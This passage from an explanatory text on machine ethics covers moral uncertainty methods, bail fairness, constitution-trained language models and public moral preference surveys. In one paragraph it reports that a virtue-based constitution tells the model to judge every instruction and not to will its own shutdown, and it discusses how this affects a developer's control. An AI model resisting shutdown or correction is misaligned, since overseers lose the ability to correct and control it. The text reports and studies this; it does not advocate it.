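where π is the chance of decision y for someone with features x, and A is the person's group. They think that rules of this type have a deontological flavour because nobody has to check their consequences. EQUALISE breaks the rule, because a high-band defendant has a two-thirds chance of release in group 1 and none in group 2.

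*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nevertheless says that due process in detention requires equal false positive rates, since each false positive is a person detained who would not have offended. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) instead classes such measures as egalitarian thinking about consequences. The due-process reading is hard to defend if the right belongs to individuals, because the court could also equalise the rates at 33% by detaining 20 more people from group 2's low band. This would wrongly detain 16 more people, help nobody in group 1 and raise the cost to 134.

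A right against needless detention supports reducing wrongful detentions, whatever the ratio between groups. Long suggests that detaining even people who would reoffend may violate their rights, but sets this objection aside because the court would then never detain anyone. A strict deontologist may see no reason to set it aside, and would then choose RELEASE. A milder deontologist who allows detention only above a 90% risk will also choose RELEASE.

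A contractualist asks who could reasonably object. The obvious objector is someone in group 1 who would not have reoffended and who says the unequal rates show that the procedure is biased against group 1. Long thinks this complaint fails, and compares it with a complaint about grades. In Long's example, a teacher's B grades are right 80% of the time in both sections of a course. In section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 wrongly get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. A student in section 2 who wrongly gets a B can complain about the grade, but changing sections would not have helped, because the teacher would have marked the same paper the same way.

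Worse predictions can also narrow the gap. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows this by degrading the risk estimates for black defendants until the two races' false positive rates were equal. By then, the estimates were barely better than random. In the bail case, a court that knew only group 1's average risk of 40% would release the whole group. The group's false positive rate would be zero only because the court had less information.

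Long does accept some complaints. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and 60% for black ones, a court that detained everyone at 8 would expose black defendants to twice the chance of wrongful detention. Defendants could also object to a needlessly inaccurate tool, or to a threshold set with too little weight on what detention does to them.

This seems right, but the score may predict the wrong thing. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but it can only learn from rearrests. Suppose a quarter of the rearrests in group 1's high band involve people who did nothing, or nothing that police would have noticed in group 2. The 60% risk of rearrest then corresponds to a 45% risk of reoffending, which is below the threshold, so even a consequentialist should release the people in that band. The unequal error rates do not prove that this has happened, but they are a good reason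 to check.

Potential victims can object too, and the strength of their complaints depends on when the contractualist measures them. DETAIN prevents 42 reoffences, each of which would cause a loss of 2, so its total benefit is 84. If 10,000 residents share the risk equally, each gains 0.0084, while each detainee loses 1. Comparing expected losses (ex ante) therefore favours RELEASE, unless the danger is concentrated on someone such as a violent defendant's former partner. If the contractualist compares actual losses (ex post), the court should detain all 200 people to prevent every reoffence it can, because one victim's loss of 2 is greater than any detainee's loss.

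The choice between Rawls and Harsanyi also matters here. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) notes that their dispute over whether to assume an equal chance of being anyone bears on the design of classification algorithms. Someone with an equal chance of being any defendant or resident would choose DETAIN, because it has the lowest total cost and so the lowest average cost. A contractualist who rejects that assumption and judges complaints ex ante will lean towards RELEASE.

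### Three ways to act without knowing which theory is right

The designer may find all three theories partly convincing and not know which is correct. This is called moral uncertainty, and it differs from uncertainty about facts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports Kyle Bogosian's argument that moral theories disagree so widely that a machine built on only one is unlikely to decide correctly.

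Suppose that the designer has these credences, or degrees of belief, in the three theories, and writes down how good each policy is according to each:

| Theory | Credence | DETAIN | RELEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0.45 | 10 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.30 | 0 | 10 |
| Contractualism | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |

The simplest method is to follow the favourite theory, the one with the highest credence. The designer then chooses DETAIN, despite thinking it is probably wrong. The result also depends on how the designer divides up the theories. If consequentialism is split into an act version at 0.25 and a rule version at 0.20, deontology becomes the favourite and the court releases everyone, even though no one's view about bail has changed.

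RELEASE wins a credence-weighted vote by 0.55 to 0.45. Splitting a theory makes no difference if both parts vote the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) uses a principle it calls Proportional Say to support voting. Under this principle, if nobody knows how to compare the theories' scores, each theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its scores.

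However, a vote ignores how much is at stake for each theory, and it can fail to produce a winner when there are more than two options. Suppose the designer adds EQUALISE. A consequentialist ranks the policies by cost as DETAIN, EQUALISE, RELEASE. A deontologist who dislikes treating equal scores unequally might rank them RELEASE, DETAIN, EQUALISE. A contractualist who takes group 1's complaint more seriously than Long does might rank them EQUALISE, RELEASE, DETAIN. DETAIN then beats EQUALISE by 0.75 to 0.25, EQUALISE beats RELEASE by 0.70 to 0.30, and RELEASE beats DETAIN by 0.55 to 0.45, so no policy beats both of the others. Changing the voting system can't remove every such problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with more than two options, any non-random system that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one theory decide everything.

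The remaining method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral theories much as a gambler treats horses:

V(a) = Σₜ cr(t) · vₜ(a)

Here cr(t) is the credence in theory t, and vₜ(a) is how choiceworthy option a is according to that theory. DETAIN gets 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. RELEASE gets 0.30 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.25, so the designer should choose DETAIN. Doubling the deontological scores, from 0 and 10 to 0 and 20, raises RELEASE to 7.25 and reverses the result, though a 9% increase would be enough to reverse it.

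The same sum can include uncertainty about facts. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, write it with a joint probability for each pair of a context c and a way of valuing options v:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Suppose there is an even chance that jail causes enough later crime to reverse the consequentialist's scores. DETAIN then drops to 2.25 and RELEASE rises to 6.5. So better evidence about the effects of jail may settle the decision sooner than further thought about the theories, at least at these credences.

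Baum and Slavkovik also point out that, even within a single moral view, it can be uncertain which features matter, how to combine them and how good an option has to be to count as permissible. In their example, a platform decides whether to remove the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Removal has one point in its favour, the protection of children, and one against, the loss of a historical document. Keeping the photograph has two points in its favour and one against. If an option needs two favourable points to be permissible, only keeping the photograph is permissible. If any unfavourable point rules an option out, neither is. Combining different moral considerations into one verdict is called moral aggregation, and it is needed even when only one person is deciding.

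### Why the theories have no common scale

Expected choiceworthiness works only if the numbers mean the same thing in every theory. A consequentialist can derive them from the costs, which are 14 higher for RELEASE than for DETAIN. Deontologists don't treat a violated right as an amount of cost, and many would hesitate to give it any number. Even if one did, doubling every deontological score would change none of the theory's choices, including those between gambles. Deontology therefore gives the designer no basis for choosing between scores of 0 and 10 and scores of 0 and 20.

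To compare costs, violated rights and complaints, the designer would need a quantity that all three measure, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Whether such a quantity exists is part of what the theories disagree about. A consequentialist might say that all three ultimately measure harm, but a deontologist denies this. Anyone who proposes an exchange rate among them is therefore making a moral claim.

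An absolute ban makes the problem worse. If a deontological theory forbids DETAIN whatever the benefit, DETAIN scores minus infinity under that theory, and even a 0.01 credence in the theory is enough to rule it out. If another theory absolutely forbids RELEASE, both options score minus infinity and the sum cannot rank them.

One response is to rescale every theory's scores to the same range. Contractualism's 0 and 5 become 0 and 10, and RELEASE wins by 5.5 to 4.5. With only two options, this is equivalent to the credence-weighted vote. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord instead favour giving the theories' scores equal variance, which also picks the same option as the vote when there are only two.

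With more options, the result depends on which ones are on the list. Suppose the designer adds the option of detaining all 200 defendants, at a cost of 200. The consequentialist's range now runs from 122 to 200, and the gap between DETAIN and RELEASE shrinks from 10 points to about 1.8. Adding a policy that nobody supports would therefore greatly reduce consequentialism's influence on the choice between those two. Giving the theories equal ranges is still a reasonable default if the designer has no idea how to compare them, but it doesn't measure how much is at stake according to each theory.

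### Letting the theories bargain

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested in 2009 that delegates could represent the theories in an imaginary parliament. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses an automated version for steering AI systems. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its estimated probability of being correct, the delegates deliberate and negotiate, and the AI follows their vote.

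The 100 seats would go to 45 consequentialists, 30 deontologists and 25 contractualists. If they voted only on DETAIN and RELEASE, RELEASE would win with 55 votes, as before. Negotiation could change the result if the delegates also had to choose a rule for donor kidneys, and the contractualists cared much more about kidneys than about bail. The consequentialists could support the contractualists' kidney rule in return for their votes on bail, and DETAIN would pass with 70 votes.

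This approach takes some account of the stakes without needing a common scale. The contractualists have to weigh decisions about kidneys against decisions about bail by their own standards, but nobody has to compare a contractualist's concern with a consequentialist's. Delegates can also propose compromises that were not among the original options, such as releasing a defendant with an electronic tag or detaining them only until a hearing the next day.

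But the outcome now depends on how the bargaining goes. The deontologists could make the contractualists the same offer, and together they have 55 seats, enough to pass both RELEASE and the kidney rule. The designer would need rules about who makes offers and whether deals are binding. Bostrom suggested that delegates should act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, so that a majority could not ignore everyone else. That helps small parties, but the designer would have to defend that choice too.

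Telling a defendant that the court is holding him because of a deal about kidneys would also be odd. A deontologist who thinks the detention violates his rights could hardly agree to trade those rights away, so the parliament may work best for theories that already allow trade-offs. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* recommends the parliament to avoid taking any one ethical system to an extreme, but says that it would not guarantee good results.

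All these methods, including the parliament, start from credences that somebody has to supply. Taking them from public opinion would involve social aggregation, which means combining different people's judgments into a collective choice. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral decision, because somebody still has to decide whose judgments count and how to combine them.

### Language models trained on different theories

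The developer of a language model can write its moral principles into a document, usually called a constitution, and train the model on answers that follow it. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of four constitutions based on different theories. One was consequentialist, one deontological and one based on Aristotle's account of virtue. The fourth, called "subordinate", told the assistant to take its ultimate goals from humans and drew on Aristotle's account of natural slavery.

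Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. This version gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the 240 requests in their main test. A much larger model then took harmful answers to other requests, criticised them using one constitution and rewrote them over several rounds. The researchers trained a copy of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones, and did the same for each constitution.

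When a user asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer described the damage to the colleague and the team, while the deontological one appealed to the colleague's inviolable dignity.

For other copies, the 500 safety examples were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in the main test, which covered many kinds of request.

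| Constitution | Broad safety training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

With broad training, the virtue model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe. The difference between the other two was not statistically significant. With training on harassment only, the consequentialist model was the safest. Narrow training also improved behaviour in areas it did not cover. After training only on illegal acts, the deontological model gave harmful answers to 15.2% of requests for misinformation and the consequentialist model to 24.4%, compared with 90.7% before any safety training.

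Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test both how safe a model is in familiar situations and how well its constitution's effects carry over to unfamiliar ones. The changes in ranking support this, but two narrow training topics are too few to establish which theory carries over best.

The models' answers also reflected some of the moral views in their constitutions. On 360 statements about ethics, the broadly trained consequentialist model gave the utilitarian answer to 82% of the utilitarian items and the deontological answer to 13% of the deontological ones. The broadly trained deontological model scored 16% on the utilitarian items and 63% on the deontological ones. The starting model had also scored 63% on deontology, so broad training had made the deontological model less utilitarian but no more deontological. With narrow training, the deontology score rose to about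 95%. The broadly trained subordinate model gave mostly hedged answers. It endorsed deference to authority less often than the starting model did, but rarely rejected such deference outright.

These results provide little evidence about which theory is right. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that all reasonable theories tend to recommend the same answers in their safety test, which mostly involves refusing harmful requests, whereas the bail case is difficult because they recommend different policies. The statements do distinguish between the theories, but agreeing with a statement about duty is different from acting on it when that requires a sacrifice.

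The harm rates also don't measure some things a developer should care about, such as whether it can correct the model or switch it off. The virtue constitution, which did best after broad training, tells the assistant to judge every instruction and not to will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation. A company that wants to keep that control might prefer a different constitution, even with a slightly higher harm rate.

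The experiment had no separate contractualist constitution. Its deontological constitution includes an article that permits a moral principle only if it can be justified to each person subject to it, which is close to Scanlon's test. The experiment therefore cannot show how a contractualist model would behave, or how much that article contributed to the deontological results. It also used one small model and basic versions of each theory, and another language model judged the answers.

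Del Pinal and colleagues consider mixing the theories by training a model on whichever constitution's answers were safest for each type of request, but they worry about creating "a kind of ethical Frankenstein" whose behaviour in new situations nobody could predict. A developer could not assume that such a model had learned to weigh the theories by credence or to bargain between them. It might instead act on one theory in one conversation and another in the next.

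### What developers have committed themselves to

The best-known constitutions from AI companies do not adopt any of the three theories. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally favors good values and practical judgment over fixed rules. It describes the character of a good and wise agent, which brings it closest to virtue ethics. But it also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, which work like the deontologist's filter. They forbid the model to do these things but do not require it to prevent others from doing them. The constitution also gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, ahead of the model's broader ethical judgment.

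OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec is organised mainly around authority and does not derive its rules from a named ethical theory. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above users'. Some rules cannot be overridden by either businesses or users. The Model Spec partly resembles the subordinate constitution, but it also limits what the people giving instructions can ask for.

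According to Anthropic's document, the model should treat ethics as an open question and keep calibrated uncertainty across different moral views. But the document doesn't specify how much credence to give each view, or whether to decide by following the favourite theory, voting, adding up expected values or bargaining. In the bail case, with the credences given above, these methods lead to different policies, so two models could both follow the document and reach different decisions about whether to detain the high band.

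## What surveys of moral preferences measure

A developer who doesn't want to decide alone how much weight to give each moral view might ask the public. Psychologists have been surveying people about driverless cars since at least 2015, usually by describing a crash and asking whom the car should spare. The answers are evidence of acceptance, but they depend a great deal on how researchers ask the question.

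### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also placed the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and their median answer was 85.

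The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number saved and was strong at five or more. In the crash case, WALL endangers one passenger to protect only two pedestrians, so the much-quoted 76% is a poor guide to what the public would think of it. The surveys also left out risk, since everyone in the stories was certain either to die or to live.

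In the third survey, respondents imagined riding in the car themselves, some of them with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying, on a scale up to 100, was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

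Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person wants other people's cars to minimise deaths and their own car to protect them. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody. But average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If people had only been afraid of making the sacrifice while others did not, a law should have made them more willing to buy, but it seems to have made them less willing.

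The surveys measured two attitudes but no behavior. The buying answers were hypothetical too, since nobody in these surveys spent any money on a car, so they don't prove what people really want or that the moral answers are just talk. The two questions also differ, and someone can consistently think that a rule would be best for everyone and not want to live under it, much as someone can think a tax fair and hope not to pay it. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the buying figures come from the beginning of a public debate and might not last.

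### Forty million decisions

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected far more answers with an online game. The player sees a picture of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, one group dies, and if it swerves, another does. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer in each of 13 dilemmas per session. Players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions.

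The dilemmas varied nine features of the situation. For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect, which for age is

AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

averaged over everything else that varied. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine values:

| Preference | Difference in the probability of being spared |
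|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

When young people are on one side and old people on the other, the car spares exactly one side, so the two groups' probabilities of being spared add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 means that players spared the young about 74.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, they spared women over men only about 56% of the time.

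Very different populations can produce the same average. Every player might spare the young in about three dilemmas out of four. Or 49% of players might always spare the young while the other 51% ignore age and so spare the young half the time by chance, which also gives 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745. In the second population, most people would be content with a car that ignored age, but the average would not show this.

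The average also depends on the mix of dilemmas. Suppose the preference for the young is 0.60 when everybody is crossing legally and 0.20 when the young are jaywalking. If half the dilemmas are of each kind, the AMCE is 0.40. If the young are jaywalking in 80% of them, it drops to 0.28, even though the preferences in each case are unchanged. The game's software generated its dilemmas to cover the nine features efficiently, so the mix is not based on real crashes.

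Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for the fit.

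The clustering method always produces clusters, because it keeps merging the most similar groups until only one is left, and the researcher decides where to stop. The researchers also rescaled the nine preferences beforehand, so countries that differed on a weak preference, such as staying on course, could end up as far apart as countries that differed on age. Still, the same clusters emerged among players who looked only at the pictures, so translation is unlikely to have produced them. The clusters also differ mostly in how strong their preferences are, and the moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three.

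Within that overall pattern, players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues presume that this reflects experience of places where people follow rules less and authorities punish violations less. If so, the game partly measured local conditions. Someone who grew up beside a road without crossings has good reason not to treat jaywalking as a fault, and might judge it differently where crossings are common.

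The players found the website and chose to play; nobody selected them to represent their countries. The standard error for age is only 0.0008, but it measures only the random error in sampling people like the players. Another ten million similar visitors would reduce it without adding any information about people who never visit such websites. In defence of the data, Awad and colleagues point out that the more a country resembles the United States culturally, the more its players' choices resemble American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This shows that the answers are more than noise, but not that the size of any preference is right for a whole country.

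### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the game's main results on roughly representative samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. Half the respondents had to choose which group a car should kill. Their choices closely matched the worldwide results, so in these two countries at least, the lack of a proper sample seems to have distorted the game's results less than one might expect. The other respondents could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally, and most did so whenever the groups differed in a personal feature such as age or gender.

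Only this third answer did not mention killing, and some people may have chosen it for that reason. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it in a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel. In the new wording, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table combines their percentages with figures from their supplementary data, as reported by Paulo and colleagues.

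| Groups | Choice when respondents had to pick | Chose "treat equally" | Chose the reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In the first row, 87.7% of people would save the women when they had to choose, but almost nobody wanted cars to take gender into account at all. A forced choice counts even a very slight preference as a full vote. This also explains why 87.7% is much higher than the figure of about 56% in the Moral Machine, where a slight preference competed with every other feature of the scenario. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a version of the game that made players choose between black and white people. The results might well reveal a racial bias, but it would be absurd to infer that the players wanted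 racist cars.

In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car whose decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as the number of people, to one whose decisions also depended on age, gender and status. This figure is less informative because respondents had to accept or reject age, gender and status together. Someone who wanted cars to spare children, and objected only to favouring the rich, had to reject all three to register that objection.

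The Moral Machine team answered with unpublished data. After their session, some players could correct the preferences that the game had inferred from their choices. Each feature had a slider, and the middle position meant indifference. Of 585,531 players who had this option, more than 99% moved at least one slider. According to Paulo and colleagues, players often moved to the middle for weak preferences, such as the one for women, but the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding stayed strong.

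Both teams agree about gender and disagree about age. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to contradict choices they have just made, which would keep the sliders near their starting points. That is plausible, but Bigman and Gray's question also has a problem, because the equal option could be worded in radically different ways, as the Moral Machine team pointed out according to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*. Paulo and colleagues say it might mean that a car ignores personal features and decides on other grounds, or that it chooses at random.

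The difference matters most in the last row of the table. If a car must hit either one person or five, choosing at random kills the five half the time. But a utilitarian could sincerely say that treating everybody's life equally means counting each as one, and so saving the five. Some of the 39.7% may have meant that. The figure fell to 17.9% with the new wording, but the second sample was also different, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

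### Who should get a kidney

Donor kidneys are a useful second case because the shortage is real and somebody must choose among patients every day. Researchers have tried to learn the public's priorities by showing people pairs of patients and asking which one should get the kidney. Some have built voting systems on these answers, which assumes that the answers are reasonably stable.

People's moral preferences are not always stable. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about the same pairs of kidney patients at different times and found that many changed their judgment. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* that people were least consistent on the pairs they found hardest.

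If people change their answers only by mistake, the changes do limited harm. Suppose 80% of people favour patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their real answer 15% of the time. The survey will show 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% for A. About a quarter of people would give different answers on two occasions, but the survey would still show a majority for A, though a smaller one than the real 80%. But people who find a choice very hard may have no settled answer, and averaging over many of them would then give a precise estimate of a preference that hardly anybody has.

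A third possibility is that people changed their minds after further thought. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked each to imagine joining a hospital committee that designs rules for allocating kidneys. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the conversation. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but began to treat those hours as a sign of quality of life when comparing a specific pair of patients. A survey that takes ten seconds per pair will mostly record the first answer, and statistics cannot settle whether that is the right one to record.

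The interviews also revealed ways of reasoning that the usual models leave out. Many researchers assume that a person gives each patient a score

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature of the patient, such as years of life gained, and each w is a fixed weight. Some of the participants did add up points in roughly this way. But half of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear treatments of a feature. One said that losing a parent was so terrible for one child or for two that it made no sense to count the children.

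No fixed weight per dependant can represent that view. Suppose having any dependants matters as much to this person as five more years of life, and a second dependant adds nothing. The person would give a kidney to a patient with one dependant and 10 years to gain over a patient with no dependants and 14 years to gain. If the model gives each year a weight of 1, this choice requires each dependant to have a weight above 4. The person would also choose a patient with one dependant and 10 years to gain over a patient with two dependants and 9 years to gain, which requires a weight below 1. A researcher could fix the model by recording only whether a patient has dependants, but would have to know in advance that this was needed. Other participants cared about dependants only if they were young, or ignored small differences in waiting time, and their views would require different changes to the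 model.

The participants didn't reason according to any one theory. They talked about who would gain the most and how many other people would benefit, as a consequentialist might, but also about fairness and whether patients had brought the disease on themselves. Keswani and colleagues note that some participants used drinking habits to predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney, while others used them to hold the patient responsible for past behaviour. Both groups might choose the lighter drinker in a survey, but they would disagree about a patient who had drunk heavily for years and then stopped for good.

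Twenty interviews can show that these ways of thinking exist but not how common they are. People may also misreport how they decide. Keswani and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy. A simple model might predict most choices correctly while being wrong about the reasons, because many pairs are easy. Its errors are likely to come in the hard pairs, where its advice would matter most.

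### People and language models choosing between patients

Language models are a tempting substitute for surveying people, since a model can answer thousands of questions in the time an interview takes. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models from 2024 and 2025 the same 14 pairs of patients that people had judged in an earlier study. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model judged the whole set 60 times.

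The models mostly agreed with the human majority in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. But when patients differed only in their number of dependants, most people favoured the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across all pairs, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority choice. For the models, the corresponding figure ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. When Dickerson and colleagues added an option such as tossing a coin, the models seldom chose it.

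The 17.31% and 0.24% figures measure different things. The human figure measures disagreement among many people, while each model's figure measures how often one system departs from its own usual answer. A single person who answered the same pairs 60 times might also be very consistent, so the figures don't show that a model is more rigid than a person. They do show that 60 runs of one model poorly represent 60 people, because minority answers nearly disappear.

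Dickerson and colleagues also trained models on a small number of human decisions. This made the models choose more like people and express indecision more often, though still not in quite the same cases where people are uncertain. Whether a hospital should want such a model is a separate question. If 17% of the public would give the kidney to the other patient, that doesn't mean the hospital should do so in 17% of identical cases, because patients could fairly ask why the same facts had led to different decisions.

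### What makes an AI use seem acceptable

Surveys can also ask about kinds of use instead of single choices. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) showed each of 589 Americans 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI. The sample was matched to the population by sex, age and politics. Participants first ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. Then they rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide about launching nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant.

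Eriksson and colleagues used the share of people who ticked each description to predict the average ratings. They fitted the model on 99 uses, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. The five descriptions together explained 91.4% of the variation between uses. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so people seem to care about more than the balance of risks and benefits.

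A figure above 90% is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it concerns averages, which cancel out most differences among people. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from systematic differences between the uses, so even predicting the averages perfectly would leave most individual disagreement unexplained. Second, the same people supplied both the descriptions and the ratings, and somebody who already dislikes a use may be quicker to call it dishonest. To reduce this effect, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the descriptions given by people who found a use acceptable with those given by people who didn't. The explained share fell to 46.6%, which is still a lot for five tick-boxes.

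The survey's "acceptable" ratings measure acceptance, meaning whether respondents approve, rather than moral acceptability. For example, the model predicts that a use by an organisation would be rated about half a point lower if the share of people calling it "unnatural" rose by 20 percentage points and nothing else changed. But unnaturalness is not a reason against anything in any of the three theories, unless it stands for something else, such as a loss of human contact. A company that wants to avoid a backlash should take the finding seriously, but its moral relevance depends on what respondents meant by the word.

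In a smaller survey, reported in *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), 197 people judged either five professional uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer and an AI that decides who is eligible for government support, or five personal health uses, and gave their reasons. The personal uses were more popular and caused less disagreement. People who rejected a use were more likely to appeal to a rule, such as that a task needs a human, than to weigh benefits against drawbacks. Deontological thinking could lead people to reject AI, but people who have already decided against a use may also find it natural to say that it is just wrong. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

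### What the answers can establish

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that surveys can help to identify what citizens expect of machines, and report that their Moral Machine survey revealed discrepancies between the public, experts and the citizens of different countries. The German ban on distinguishing by age is a good test of how much we can learn from a survey about such a discrepancy. In 2018, Awad and colleagues thought the ban clearly clashed with public preferences, and predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children. But Bigman and Gray cited the same ban as an example of the equal treatment that people want.

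Both studies could be right. Most respondents who saw the reworded option wanted cars to ignore age, while nearly all of those who had to choose saved the child. A parliament that banned cars from considering age might therefore have public support when it voted but lose it after the first crash in which the ban made a difference. Neither study surveyed Germans in particular, but surveys could test this prediction, and its truth does not depend on whether the ban is justified.

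Some other descriptions of people's preferences are better supported. Most respondents wanted cars to save more people rather than fewer in the forced choices, with both wordings of the equal option, and on the sliders. Because the result held across these formats, it is probably not a product of any one of them. There is also good evidence that people don't want cars to consider gender, at least in Britain and the United States.

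These surveys don't show what the public thinks about the crash case. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people liked a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten, but disliked a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another. The surveys didn't offer anyone a choice like PAVEMENT, which puts one bystander at a high risk to spare two pedestrians a somewhat lower one. To find out what people think of that choice, researchers would have to state the risks, say whether treating people equally means ignoring who they are or drawing lots, and sample the people who would live with the cars, including those who work on the pavement. They would also need to ask again a few weeks later, preferably after respondents had argued about it with somebody who disagreed.

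## Turning many people's judgments into one rule

Even a perfect survey would leave a designer with thousands of conflicting answers about how to program a single car. Some researchers have therefore proposed treating the answers as votes and programming the car to do whatever a voting method selects.

### Asking a million players what the car should do

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the Moral Machine data. They accept that nobody has an agreed set of correct principles to program, and argue that a car can manage without one by aggregating people's opinions. The car would consult the system only when it had no technical way out of a dilemma and the law did not settle the matter. The method has four steps:

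1. **Collect choices.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. The team had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 players, or about 14 each.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** The software describes an outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of people and whether they were crossing legally. It estimates a list of weights β for each voter, whose score for x is a weighted sum, β · x, as in the models of kidney decisions.
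3. **Summarise the models.** The software averages all the voters' weights into a single list, because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency.
4. **Choose.** The car applies a voting rule to the summary model. In practice, it picks the outcome with the highest average score.

The second step assumes that people choose somewhat randomly. The chance that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

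P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 0.5 gives 69% and a difference of 2 gives 98%.

The fourth step seems to avoid an old argument about which voting rule is best. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in this kind of summary model, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first under most common voting rules. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend this result and think it lets designers avoid many impossibility theorems about voting.

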